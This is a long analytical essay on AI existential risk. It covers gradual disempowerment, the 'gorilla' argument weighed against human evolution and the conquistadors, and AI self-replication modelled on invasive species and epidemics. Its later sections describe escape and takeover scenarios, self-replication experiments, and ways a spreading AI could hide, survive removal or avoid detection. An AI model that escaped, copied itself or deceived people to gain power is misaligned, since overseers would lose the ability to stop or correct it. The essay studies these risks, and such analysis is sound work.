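A society can rely heavily on a technology and still be able to give it up. Suppose a country could manage for a month without the AI systems that run its power grid and distribute its food, but would need two years to train people to replace them. It couldn't switch the systems off immediately, but it could keep them running until those people were trained. The training would be harder if nobody still had the skills. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills as soon as they think AI will take them over, which could be well before it does.

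The political obstacles may be greater than the technical ones. Somebody would have to pay for those two years while rival countries and companies kept the savings from automation. People who wanted to go back would also need enough power to insist on it, and according to the argument they would have lost that power.

This view therefore also has a threshold, but it is a level of dependence on AI rather than a level of intelligence. Christiano mentions a point after which society could not recover if its automated systems failed together. Kulveit and colleagues list such tipping points among the open research questions, and Kasirzadeh doesn't try to estimate where they are. A country might cross its threshold years before anything terrible happened, so a lack of visible harm would be weak evidence that it was still safe. The threshold could also move, since a country that kept training human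 engineers and officials could rely more on AI before its dependence became permanent.

Whether crossing it would be existential depends on what people lost. If they could no longer get enough food or energy, they could die out. Relative disempowerment is harder to judge, because people might live comfortably for centuries. Kulveit and colleagues still count it as an enormous loss of potential, since humanity could no longer direct resources towards the ends it chose. It would be existential by Bostrom's definition if the loss were drastic and permanent. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse on average. If the worst possible failure were certain, he would put the loss close to 100%. Someone who cares mainly about survival and comfort would consider relative disempowerment a much smaller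 loss.

Since nobody knows where the threshold is, Kasirzadeh wants regulators in different sectors to watch for accumulating damage and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and restricting what AI systems can own. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it.

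## Whether greater intelligence brings power: the evidence from humans

People who expect superintelligence to be uniquely dangerous often argue by comparing humans with other animals. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on what people do. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the name "gorilla problem" to the question of whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside substantially more intelligent machines. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (existential risk) sets out the reasoning in three steps.

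1. Humans control the world, and have driven other species extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. If another "species" with better cognitive abilities appears, humans will therefore lose control of the future, which will lose most of its value.
3. AI will become that species.

Bostrom made a version of this argument in 2015, saying that chimpanzees have never managed to switch humanity off because people can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be much better at this than we are. Carlsmith calls the argument "very far from airtight" but still uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk.

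Human history is evidence about the first step but not the second, which depends on what the new species wants. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any sense. Greater intelligence doesn't generally give one animal power over another, so humans may owe their position to something more specific.

### Knowledge that nobody could work out alone

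Humans live across a wider range than any other land vertebrate. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that this is because people learn from one another, so knowledge accumulates over generations until it far exceeds what anyone could discover in a lifetime. They accept that the average person is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and at reasoning about causes, but they don't think people are clever enough to work out individually how to live in so many places.

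Their main example is winter on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where monthly temperatures average between −25°C and −35°C. The Inuit who lived there wore layered clothing made of caribou skin, taken in autumn when the fur was the right thickness. They heated snow houses with stone lamps that burned seal fat, and they found seals by checking their breathing holes. They had no suitable wood for strong bows, so they strengthened weak ones by lashing a web of sinew to the backs.

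The British explorer John Franklin's expedition was trapped in the ice near King William Island in 1846, with an extensive library and food for three years. The men had the same natural intelligence as the local Inuit and two years to use it, but they all died of starvation and scurvy. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the Inuit how to hunt seals and make skin clothing, and survived. Franklin's men may also have had lead poisoning, so their deaths are not clear evidence of what intelligence can do.

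A better test comes from northwest Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older and more knowledgeable members of an isolated Inuit group that buried the dead with their belongings. The survivors were no less intelligent than before and remembered kayaks, bows and fishing spears, but they couldn't make them. They went without these tools for about 40 years, and their numbers fell, until migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back.

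Culture can also produce designs that nobody planned. In 1824 a Greenlandic hunter, Jens Reimer, fixed a wooden plate to his kayak to hold it steady while he fired a gun. The plate worked badly. Younger hunters copied it, but they were embarrassed by their crude versions and hid them below the waterline, where the plates turned out to work.

But copying alone doesn't make a population more capable. Boyd and colleagues explain this with evolutionary models. Suppose a skill is worth 10 units and working it out alone takes effort worth three, so an independent learner gains seven. An imitator avoids that effort and at first gains all 10. As imitation spreads, more people copy other imitators, and when conditions change they are left with outdated skills. Imitation stops spreading when copied skills work only 70% of the time. Imitators then also gain seven on average, and the population is no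 better off than if everyone had learned alone. Culture helps only if it also produces better knowledge, for example by preserving small improvements or by leading people to copy whoever is most successful.

This matters for the reply that AI systems can copy themselves. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would all start with the same knowledge, and would get ahead of people only by finding things out and keeping what worked. They could do this very efficiently, since one copy could pass a discovery to all the others almost at once. They would also start with much of what people already know, because a language model learns mostly from human writing. That puts them closer to Amundsen's position than Franklin's. Grace notes that some knowledge isn't written down anywhere. For example, a factory's owner benefits from the thinking that went into its machines without being able to explain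 it. Even so, her best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at learning from humanity's stock of information and at coordinating.

The cultural account may also contain a threshold of intelligence. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* suggests that some species never come to rely on learning from one another because their members don't know enough to be worth copying. If so, a modest improvement in individual minds could have made cumulative culture possible, and culture could then have produced most of humans' enormous advantage in power over chimpanzees, even if humans were not far more intelligent at first.

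### Comparing children with apes

If people are simply more intelligent than apes in general, young children should beat apes at every kind of mental task, but if the main human advantage is learning from others, they should be ahead mostly on social tasks. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who were too young for school or reading to have had much effect.

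Each participant spent three to five hours on the same 16 tasks. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it moved, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution they had just watched, follow someone's gaze or work out what a person was trying to do.

On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time, and orangutans about 59%. Chimpanzees did better than children at adding quantities and using the stick. On the social tasks, the children were right about 74% of the time and the apes between 33% and 36%.

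The result fits the cultural account, but the comparison had weaknesses. Humans ran the tests, so the apes, unlike the children, had to read signals from another species. The children had also been using language for about a year. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 monkeys given the tests had results largely similar to those of the apes, so the tests may miss some differences in intelligence. Chimpanzees also have more social skill than researchers once thought. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, they seem to anticipate what someone with a false belief will do.

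A test of toddlers also cannot show how much of an adult's ability comes from culture. Herrmann and colleagues think most of it does, and that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

### How one human species replaced the others

Homo sapiens once shared the world with other kinds of human, who were much closer to us than gorillas are. *How Homo sapiens Became the Ultimate Invasive Species*, a Scientific American article by the archaeologist Curtis Marean, describes how our species spread. People who looked like us appeared in Africa about 200,000 years ago and stayed there for tens of thousands of years. One group reached the Middle East about 100,000 years ago but got no further. Sometime after 70,000 years ago, a small population left Africa, and its descendants reached Australia by at least 45,000 years ago and the Americas by about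 14,000 years ago. The Neanderthals in Europe and the Denisovans in Asia died out shortly after these newcomers arrived.

Researchers disagree about why. Some credit the newcomers' more sophisticated brains, some credit their weapons, and others think changes in climate had already weakened the other humans. Marean thinks advanced cognition mattered, but only combined with new weapons and an inborn willingness to cooperate with strangers. His team's excavations on the South African coast show that people were eating shellfish there by 160,000 years ago. He argues that rich shellfish beds were worth fighting over, and that groups whose members cooperated won the fights. By about 71,000 years ago, people there were making stone points too small to use by hand, which he thinks were parts of projectile weapons.

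The dates and tools are better established than the explanation. We can't tell from stone points whether cooperation was inborn or learned, and Boyd and colleagues put far more weight on learning. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) instead stress hunter-gatherers' frequent movement between camps and cooperation with unrelated people. They say the adaptive reasons for the evolution of human culture remain unclear. Marean also thinks modern humans exterminated the Neanderthals, but he presents this as the most likely explanation, not something archaeologists have shown. The two species sometimes interbred, and many people today carry Neanderthal DNA.

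The timing counts against the simplest version of the gorilla argument. If individual intelligence had been enough, people who looked like us should not have taken more than 100,000 years to settle permanently outside Africa, unless their brains changed later in ways that bones don't show. But Marean's account is not reassuring about AI. Both species had inherited stone-tipped spears, and he thinks this kept them evenly matched for a time. If he is right, better weapons and teamwork were enough to end a species whose abilities were not far below our own. They could also be enough for an AI whose lead over us was much smaller than our lead over gorillas.

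### What the conquistadors had

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and within about two years his side had taken the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor and ruled through him. These conquests can be explained without supposing that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they conquered. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2020) argues from these cases that a small group can sometimes take over a large part of the world with only a modest advantage.

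Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards' technology was necessary but not enough. Steel and horses helped, but the guns took about two minutes to reload, and many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth, which was almost as good. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the Spaniards' other advantage was strategic and diplomatic cunning, which they had learned from earlier conquests. Pizarro, for instance, presumably knew how Cortés had taken an emperor hostage. This advantage was a product of culture, because the Spaniards had inherited experience of invading unfamiliar societies and the Aztecs and Incas had no comparable experience of such invaders.

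Historians put much more stress on the Spaniards' local allies. The historian Matthew Restall considers it a myth that Cortés and 500 Spaniards brought down the Aztec empire, since tens of thousands of Mesoamericans served as warriors, guides and translators (Oxford University Press, 2021). By Kokotajlo's own figures, the final assault involved about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, so about one attacker in a hundred was Spanish. Restall sees Cortés as "a mediocre captain" who was lucky to survive a civil war among indigenous peoples (HistoryNet). He also points out that the Spaniards took decades to control even the core areas of Mexico and Peru (ICT, a Native American news site).

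Disease also helped the Spanish. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlán in the summer of 1520. Smallpox devastated the city between September and December, according to the University of Warwick's *The Conquest of the Mainland*, and the final assault began the following May. The army outside the city also contributed to the fall of the Aztec civilisation, which Sotos attributes to smallpox. Pizarro, too, arrived during an epidemic, and during an Inca civil war.

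After readers raised the importance of disease, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos. He withdrew this concession after reading three long histories. His best evidence is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Plague and civil war played no part in his success, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. But Albuquerque wanted only ports, not whole empires, and he relied on local allies. Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, looked for successes, so his three cases don't show how often such attempts work. He estimates that half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

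The historians' account changes the lesson for AI. Cortés's allies had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with them. Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory attracts allies for the next. A commenter on the talk compares this process to an epidemic, in that once a small advantage passes some threshold, the size of the conquest may depend more on the number of people to conquer than on the size of the advantage.

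Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might begin as a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, and by the end the advisers are in charge. The group would first have to trust its advisers with a great deal. The conquistadors also needed standing, and Kokotajlo notes that their claim to speak for a powerful king may have got them their meetings with emperors. An AI would need people to give it such standing, or would have to gain it by deception.

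### Why cleverness may not be enough

Grace compares a genius in the Stone Age with an average American today. The genius might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while the American can order drinks from across the oceans. Nearly all of the difference comes from the society around them. An AI with human-level intelligence and nothing else would be like the Stone Age genius, and even one twice as intelligent as any person would add little to what society already has. The first atomic bomb took about 100,000 people several years to build, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

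Individual intelligence does not seem to bring enormous power within a society either. Grace cites a very rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than average, and notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. People may be too alike for us to learn much from these comparisons about a machine far outside the human range. Grace answers that the human range can be wide. Chess computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't match the world champion until 1997. But chess is only one skill, and incomes show the value of extra intelligence only among people who have much the same rights and tools. We can't infer from incomes what a system could do with abilities that no person has.

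Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. A much more intelligent system couldn't win at noughts and crosses more often than a careful person, and it probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead, because small errors in knowledge of the atmosphere grow too quickly. Medical research might still go slowly, because thinking is not the main thing that holds it up. Grace accepts that there is more room for improvement in contests, where even a slight advantage can decide who wins. Conflict between people and AI would be such a contest.

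People competing with AI systems would have tools of their own. An AI agent making art in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a 2022 artist using the latest software. People may also refuse to trust systems whose aims they don't understand. And if AI systems receive no wages and own no property, the proceeds of their work go to the systems' owners. Overall, Grace thinks AI systems of roughly human ability would not destroy the world immediately or gain power as easily as people imagine.

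Much of this depends on people choosing to withhold power, whereas the arguments about social reach begin with people handing it over because they benefit. Grace's Stone Age comparison also concerns only one mind, and she agrees that many systems working together could have far more effect. In her view, the important questions are how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it serves their own ends.

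Grace also objects that the case for AI risk proves too much, because it would apply to large corporations as well. They pursue goals, do things no individual could do and have aims that don't match everyone else's, yet we don't usually expect them to end humanity. A possible answer is that corporations are made of people, who can refuse orders and who need food and clean air themselves. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when corporations are no longer made of people.

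### What it takes to wipe out a species

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use biology to dispute the gorilla argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They say that one species drives another extinct by competing for its resources, by hunting or consuming it, or by changing its environment, and that superior intelligence is not the deciding factor. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

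Richards and colleagues argue that AI can't at present compete with us for resources, hunt us or damage the environment by itself. People supply its electricity, chips and cables, it has no body, and the environmental damage from data centres is up to the people who build them. A superintelligence would presumably see that it needed people and try to preserve them. It could do without them only if machines ran everything from mines to chip factories, and people would notice each step towards that and could intervene. Richards and colleagues call these steps "checkpoints". They conclude that extinction is unlikely, though they don't claim it is impossible, and that it should not be a global priority.

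Their argument is strong against a sudden takeover by a system with no machines to maintain it. But the example of the plants is not reassuring, because it shows that something without intelligence can cause a mass extinction, as the writers who stress adaptation would expect.

An AI's dependence on people is also weaker protection than it sounds. People depend on cattle and so keep many of them, but the cattle don't decide what happens to them. An AI that needed human technicians would have a reason to keep some technicians alive, but not to leave humanity in charge. The protection also shrinks as machines take over more of the work, and competition gives companies and governments reasons to continue past each point where they could stop.

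Richards and colleagues consider that an AI might manipulate people into building power plants or using weapons for it. They recommend teaching people about AI and developing tools against manipulation, as organisations already do against fraudulent emails. This would help, but participants in persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were largely unable to tell which of an AI's claims were false.

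### What follows for the four positions

The human record is bad evidence for the claim that danger begins only at superintelligence. People gained power over other animals through shared knowledge, and some gained power over other people without being more intelligent. The record fits a sharp rise in danger better, since a small change in individual minds may have set off the growth of human culture. It also suggests that "more intelligent than any person" is too low a threshold for one machine acting alone, which would face all of civilisation. Bostrom allows for this by defining a superpower relative to everyone else combined. A system that met his definition would be as dangerous as he says, however humans became powerful.

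Those who think a few dangerous capabilities are enough can point to the conquistadors, who had a real but limited advantage in weapons and diplomacy. That advantage might have achieved very little against a united empire that expected an attack. This supports Sotala's view that the level of skill an AI needs depends on the state of its opponents.

Cultural evolution gives some support to the writers who stress adaptation, because a population can arrive at a design, such as the kayak, that no member had worked out. But the hunters who spread the kayak could judge whether it worked, so this was not adaptation without intelligence. Smallpox is a better example of that, although in Mexico it reduced the Aztecs' power in large part by weakening them before an army attacked.

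The human evidence most supports social reach as a source of power. Cortés won with other people's armies, and Grace's average American gets nearly everything from other people's work. But Cortés wanted to rule, and used his allies to do it. His case shows how an actor with ambitions can turn a place in society into power, but not that AI systems without such ambitions would end up ruling us. The argument for that outcome still depends on institutions no longer needing people.

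## Whether software could spread like a pathogen or an invasive species

Cortés needed tens of thousands of allies to bring down an empire, but some invasive species do great damage without allies or much intelligence. The brown tree snake reached Guam soon after the Second World War, probably as a stowaway in American military cargo. It wiped out 10 of the island's 12 native species of forest bird, including a crow, which belongs to one of the most intelligent families of birds. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Perrigo (2026) proposed invasive species as a guide to the risks of an AI escape in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*.

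### What makes an invasion succeed

Biologists divide an invasion into stages. People carry a species to a new region, some individuals get into the wild, they establish a population that maintains itself, and the population spreads. Most species fail at one of these stages. In the 1990s the British ecologist Mark Williamson proposed a rough "tens rule". About one imported species in ten gets into the wild, one in ten of those establishes itself, and one in ten of those becomes a pest, which works out to about one imported species in 1,000.

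The tens rule doesn't hold for every group of species. In 2005 the ecologists Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer found that about half of the fish, bird and mammal species introduced between Europe and North America established themselves, and about half of those spread. That means about one in four introduced species spread, compared with one in 100 under the rule. Nobody knows which rate would be closer to that of escaped AIs.

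Repeated introductions give a species more chances to establish itself. Rabbits reached Australia with the first British fleet in 1788, and people brought more for decades. But a genetic study published in 2022 traced the mainland invasion mainly to 24 rabbits a landowner imported from England in 1859. These had wild ancestry, while earlier arrivals had mostly been tame. One introduction can therefore succeed after many others have failed, through luck or because the animals are better suited to the new place.

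On Guam the snake also had few natural enemies, and its prey had evolved without tree-climbing snakes. In some places there were about 50 snakes per hectare. The snake had probably spread across the whole island by the late 1960s, but researchers still suspected pesticides or disease when the birds began to vanish. The ecologist Julie Savidge published the decisive evidence that the snake was responsible in 1987, when it was far too late to remove it. Snakes climbing on electrical equipment also caused more than 1,600 power cuts between 1978 and 1997.

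People found eight brown tree snakes in Hawaii between 1981 and 1998, but no population is known to have established itself there. Inspectors on Guam use dogs to search outgoing cargo for snakes, which reduces the number of introductions.

Epidemiologists can express several of these conditions in the reproduction number, *R*. For software that copies itself, a simple version is

*R* = *a* × *v* × *p* × *d*

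where *a* is the number of machines each copy tries to enter per day, *v* is the share of those machines that are vulnerable, *p* is the chance that an attempt on a vulnerable machine succeeds, and *d* is the number of days a copy lasts before someone removes it. Suppose a program tries two machines a day, 10% of them are vulnerable, half of the attempts on those succeed, and each copy lasts 20 days. *R* is then 2. If defenders find and delete copies after eight days instead of 20, *R* falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks.

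Natural enemies and quick detection reduce *d*. Quick detection also leaves fewer copies to clean up. If the number of copies doubles every five days, one copy becomes 64 in a month and about 260,000 in three months. Intelligence doesn't appear in the formula, though a clever program might raise *p* by finding a way into more machines, or raise *d* by hiding.

### One escape or ten

*R* is the average number of successors per copy, so a single escaped copy may leave more or fewer. If *R* is 1.1, each copy has a 33% chance of leaving none, assuming the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events.

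When *R* is below 1, every outbreak dies out eventually. The average total number of copies, including the first, is 1 + *R* + *R*² + …, which equals 1 / (1 − *R*). At *R* = 0.9, that is 10 copies.

When *R* is above 1, some outbreaks still die out. Let *q* be the chance that the line of descent from one copy ends. It ends only if the line from every successor ends, and for a Poisson number of successors this means that

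*q* = e^(−*R*(1 − *q*))

At *R* = 1.1, *q* is about 0.82, so a single escape has about an 18% chance of persisting. With ten independent escapes, the chance that at least one persists is 1 − *q*¹⁰, or about 86%.

| *R* | Average number of copies before the outbreak ends | Chance that one escape persists | Chance that at least one of ten persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
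| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.01 | – | 2% | 18% |
| 1.1 | – | 18% | 86% |
| 1.5 | – | 58% | Over 99.9% |

A run of failed escapes can therefore give false comfort. At *R* = 1.1, there is still a 46% chance that four escapes all die out.

The calculation assumes that *R* stays the same and that each copy survives or fails independently. In practice, *R* falls as a program runs out of vulnerable machines, and one security update can remove many copies at once. If a few copies produce many new copies and most produce none, more escapes will fail early. "Persists" here means only that the outbreak survives the early period when chance could end it.

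There is a threshold, but it depends on how fast the software spreads compared with how fast people remove it. Programs with no intelligence passed it long ago. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, or self-copying program, that infected about 10% of all computers on the early internet within 24 hours. It used flaws that administrators already knew about but had not bothered to fix, according to *The rise of Moltbook* (Edwards, 2026). The new possibility is a worm that can work out how to enter a machine its author never thought of.

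### Tests of self-copying

An ordinary computer worm is a small program. An AI worm that carries its own model must also copy the model's weights, which take up many gigabytes, onto a machine that can run them.

The UK's AI Security Institute began by separately testing the skills a model would need to replicate itself. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, which tests whether models can obtain resources, get model weights out of a developer's systems, copy themselves onto other computers and stay there for a long time. They found that the leading models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. According to the Institute, the models were good at obtaining computing power but bad at copying themselves onto it and keeping access. It also cautions that a model could pass every component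 test and still fail to replicate itself. TakeOverBench's *RepliBench* page lists a score of 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Later models are much more capable.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process in an easier setting in 2025. They let 32 AI systems run commands on a computer and told each to make a working copy of itself. Eleven succeeded without further help, including one with only 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. The systems already had permission to use the computer, so the experiment tested copying but not breaking in.

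In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether an agent could also break into another computer on a test network and start a working copy there, which could then attack the next one. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts. The smaller and newer Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% while running on a single graphics processor. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, but these two were installing Qwen's weights, not their own. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports a rise from 6% to 81% in one year. That is a fair measure of how much agents have improved at the task, but the 81% doesn't show a leading commercial model copying itself.

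In *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Landymore quotes Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, as fearing that soon "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", since it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world.

The research group CleverHans built a worm that used a language model to reason about each new target. Infected machines too weak to run the model sent their queries to infected machines with graphics processors. The Rogue AI Agent Tracker, a website that follows such results, reports that in 15 experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines and copied itself for up to seven generations. The researchers withheld operational details so that others couldn't easily repeat the attack.

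Some stages of an attack can be much harder than others. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes an AI worm that found a weakness in about 80% of cases and exploited it in about 53% of those. After a successful exploit, it copied itself 88% of the time, with some ready-made tools for that step. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 37%.

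### Anthropic's television boxes

In September 2026 Amodei warned that within a year AI might take over "the entire internet" with a "persistent botnet", a network of devices that someone controls without their owners' permission. Reuters reported that a post by his company, Anthropic, on 12 October seems to be the first attempt to explain how this might happen (*AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*, 2026). *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) suggests that small models may be able to spread across cheap household devices within months.

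The evidence comes from separate experiments. In one, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, got a model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. When it passed notes from one generation to the next, a simple kind of heredity, its success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*.

In another experiment, the researchers ran a larger model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across 15 unbranded Android television boxes costing about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* in Tom's Hardware. At that rate, a page of text would take about half an hour.

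The most complete test used eight simulated Android devices, each with an unprotected entry point that the researchers had left open. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, spread the software to all eight devices in four of five trials and to seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it, and it installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the devices. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the process without GLM-5.2's help.

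Anthropic has therefore shown that a very large model can spread a small one across undefended machines, and that a small model can do parts of the job. It has not shown that a small model can spread itself. Zhou and Freeman expect models of up to 30 billion parameters to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They measure that rate with a general index of AI capability, so their forecast assumes that skill at spreading will improve along with general capability.

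### From success rates to *R*

None of these experiments measured *R* on the open internet. At the 37% success rate in Import AI's figures, a copy would need to make an average of three attempts before its removal to give an *R* of 1.1. If only 1% of attempts succeeded on real machines, it would need 110. We can't infer from a laboratory success rate how many attempts a copy would get before someone noticed it.

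Spread also depends on how long each copy takes to reproduce. Anthropic estimates that Qwen3.5-9B, working at the speed of the television boxes, would take between 28 and 51 hours to get a model running on a new device. If each attempt took 51 hours and succeeded 45% of the time, and all the other steps were instant and never failed, a copy would produce a successor about every 4.7 days. *R* would then be above 1 only if copies lasted longer than that on average. At the 84% success rate that the model reached with notes, they would have to last longer than about 2.5 days. Real times would be longer because the other steps also take time and sometimes fail.

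Software could more easily stay hidden for a few days on a cheap television box that nobody monitors than on a bank's servers. Centrum.cz cites research on Kimwolf, a botnet that used millions of such devices without their owners' knowledge. Software that copies itself slowly could therefore still spread if each copy survives long enough, just as elephant populations can grow even though elephants breed much more slowly than rabbits.

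Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices, about as many as Kimwolf had at its peak, would take AI agents around 6,300 years of combined work even at the fastest speed. But the agents would work in parallel, and their number would keep growing. One copy would become two million after about 21 doublings, which would take about 15 weeks if the number doubled every five days.

The more serious difficulty is that such a network could do little. Anthropic estimates that a botnet of Kimwolf's size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B, with each copy spread over 15 devices. The whole network would have only about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which is less than many companies have. This population would fall far short of Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of human-level workers, and according to Centrum.cz, Anthropic compares it to simple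 organisms or a swarm of fruit flies.

The network could still be a nuisance, or worse if someone combined it with other systems. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*, Zhou and Freeman suggest that a realistic worst case might involve a swarm of different models on different hardware. They call slow replicators a "bellwether" for faster ones that could enter better-protected machines.

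### Objections and replies

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that very few computers in the world could host today's most capable models, which need huge data centres just to run. He calls it "completely unrealistic" for them to spread widely. This is a strong objection to the idea that a leading model could escape and appear everywhere at once, but it is weaker against small models. Qwen3.6-27B needed only one processor in Palisade's test. The outcome depends on whether small models become capable enough before defenders adapt, and smaller models have often matched capable larger ones soon after they appeared.

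An AI might also get hardware without breaking into it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, imagines a system that contacts a cloud computing provider and either pays for its own service or runs on the account of someone who doesn't notice. He thinks its developer could no longer switch it off. But the provider still could if it found out.

Some agents don't need to copy a model to spread. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes agents built with OpenClaw, software that helps a language model act over long periods. A set of text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, distinguishes one of these agents from another. The files are roughly 20 million times smaller than GLM-5.2, so moving them would attract little attention. The agent would still need a model to run. If it used a company's model over the internet, the company could cut it off,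 so the worm would again have a central point of failure.

Moving weights also makes an infection easier to detect. Tom's Hardware argues that defenders could easily spot the heavy traffic from sending files of several gigabytes to each new device and from communication between devices that share a model. Anthropic replies that devices could download the weights from public websites and that not every infected machine would have to host a model. This would reduce the traffic between infected machines, but a company that hosts popular models might notice large numbers of television boxes downloading the same one.

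Other critics object that the tests relied on planted weaknesses. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* notes that Palisade's agents attacked machines that researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. Anthropic also removed some security steps for its test. Such tests overstate what the agents could do against a well-defended company. They may be more realistic for the worst-defended devices, because some cheap television boxes leave the factory with an opening like the one in Anthropic's test. Gulf News adds that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to fix their software.

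Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* reports that Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doesn't think getting a small model to work on cheap televisions amounts to a security crisis. He found the paper interesting but saw some "vendor exaggeration" in it. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in AI being seen as powerful, but that is a reason to check its results rather than dismiss them. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, accepted that the tests took place in controlled conditions but was still worried by the idea of a worm that improvises.

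In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems. Botnets have infected household devices for years. Mirai, which appeared in 2016, tried default passwords on devices across the internet, but its creators had to prepare its attacks in advance for a limited range of devices. AI could remove that limit, and it might not need a model on every device to do so. An ordinary worm could handle the routine steps and consult an AI only when it met something unfamiliar. According to Tom's Hardware, this would bring some of the benefits at much lower cost.

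The experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals automating known attacks than about AI spreading out of control. Deliberate release is the more likely beginning, because a criminal can make money from a worm, while a rogue AI would first need some aim that spreading would serve. But once a worm was spreading on its own, its author might not be able to recall it, and it could do damage the author never intended, as the Morris worm did in 1988.

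### Where the comparisons fail

Ecologists disagree about what "invasive" means. American federal policy uses the word for non-native species that do harm or are likely to, while many ecologists use it for any introduced species that spreads widely, harmful or not. In 2011 Mark Davis and 18 other ecologists argued in Nature that people should judge species by their effects rather than their origins. They noted that the insect they suspected of killing the most trees in North America, the mountain pine beetle, is native there. In response, 141 scientists objected that Davis and his colleagues had played down the harm from introduced species, which may take decades to appear.

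*R* measures spread but not harm. A program that quietly runs on a million television boxes might do very little, while one that a hospital or power company has installed on purpose could be much more dangerous without copying itself. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals worldwide, according to Gulf News. But a spreading program that does no harm at first isn't necessarily safe, because somebody could later find a harmful use for it.

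Software also depends on hardware that it cannot grow. A snake can turn the birds it eats into more snakes, but a computer worm can only occupy machines that people have built and continue to power. This limits the worm's numbers unless it can control factories or pay people to build more machines. People can also disconnect or wipe an infected machine, which they can't do to an infected patient.

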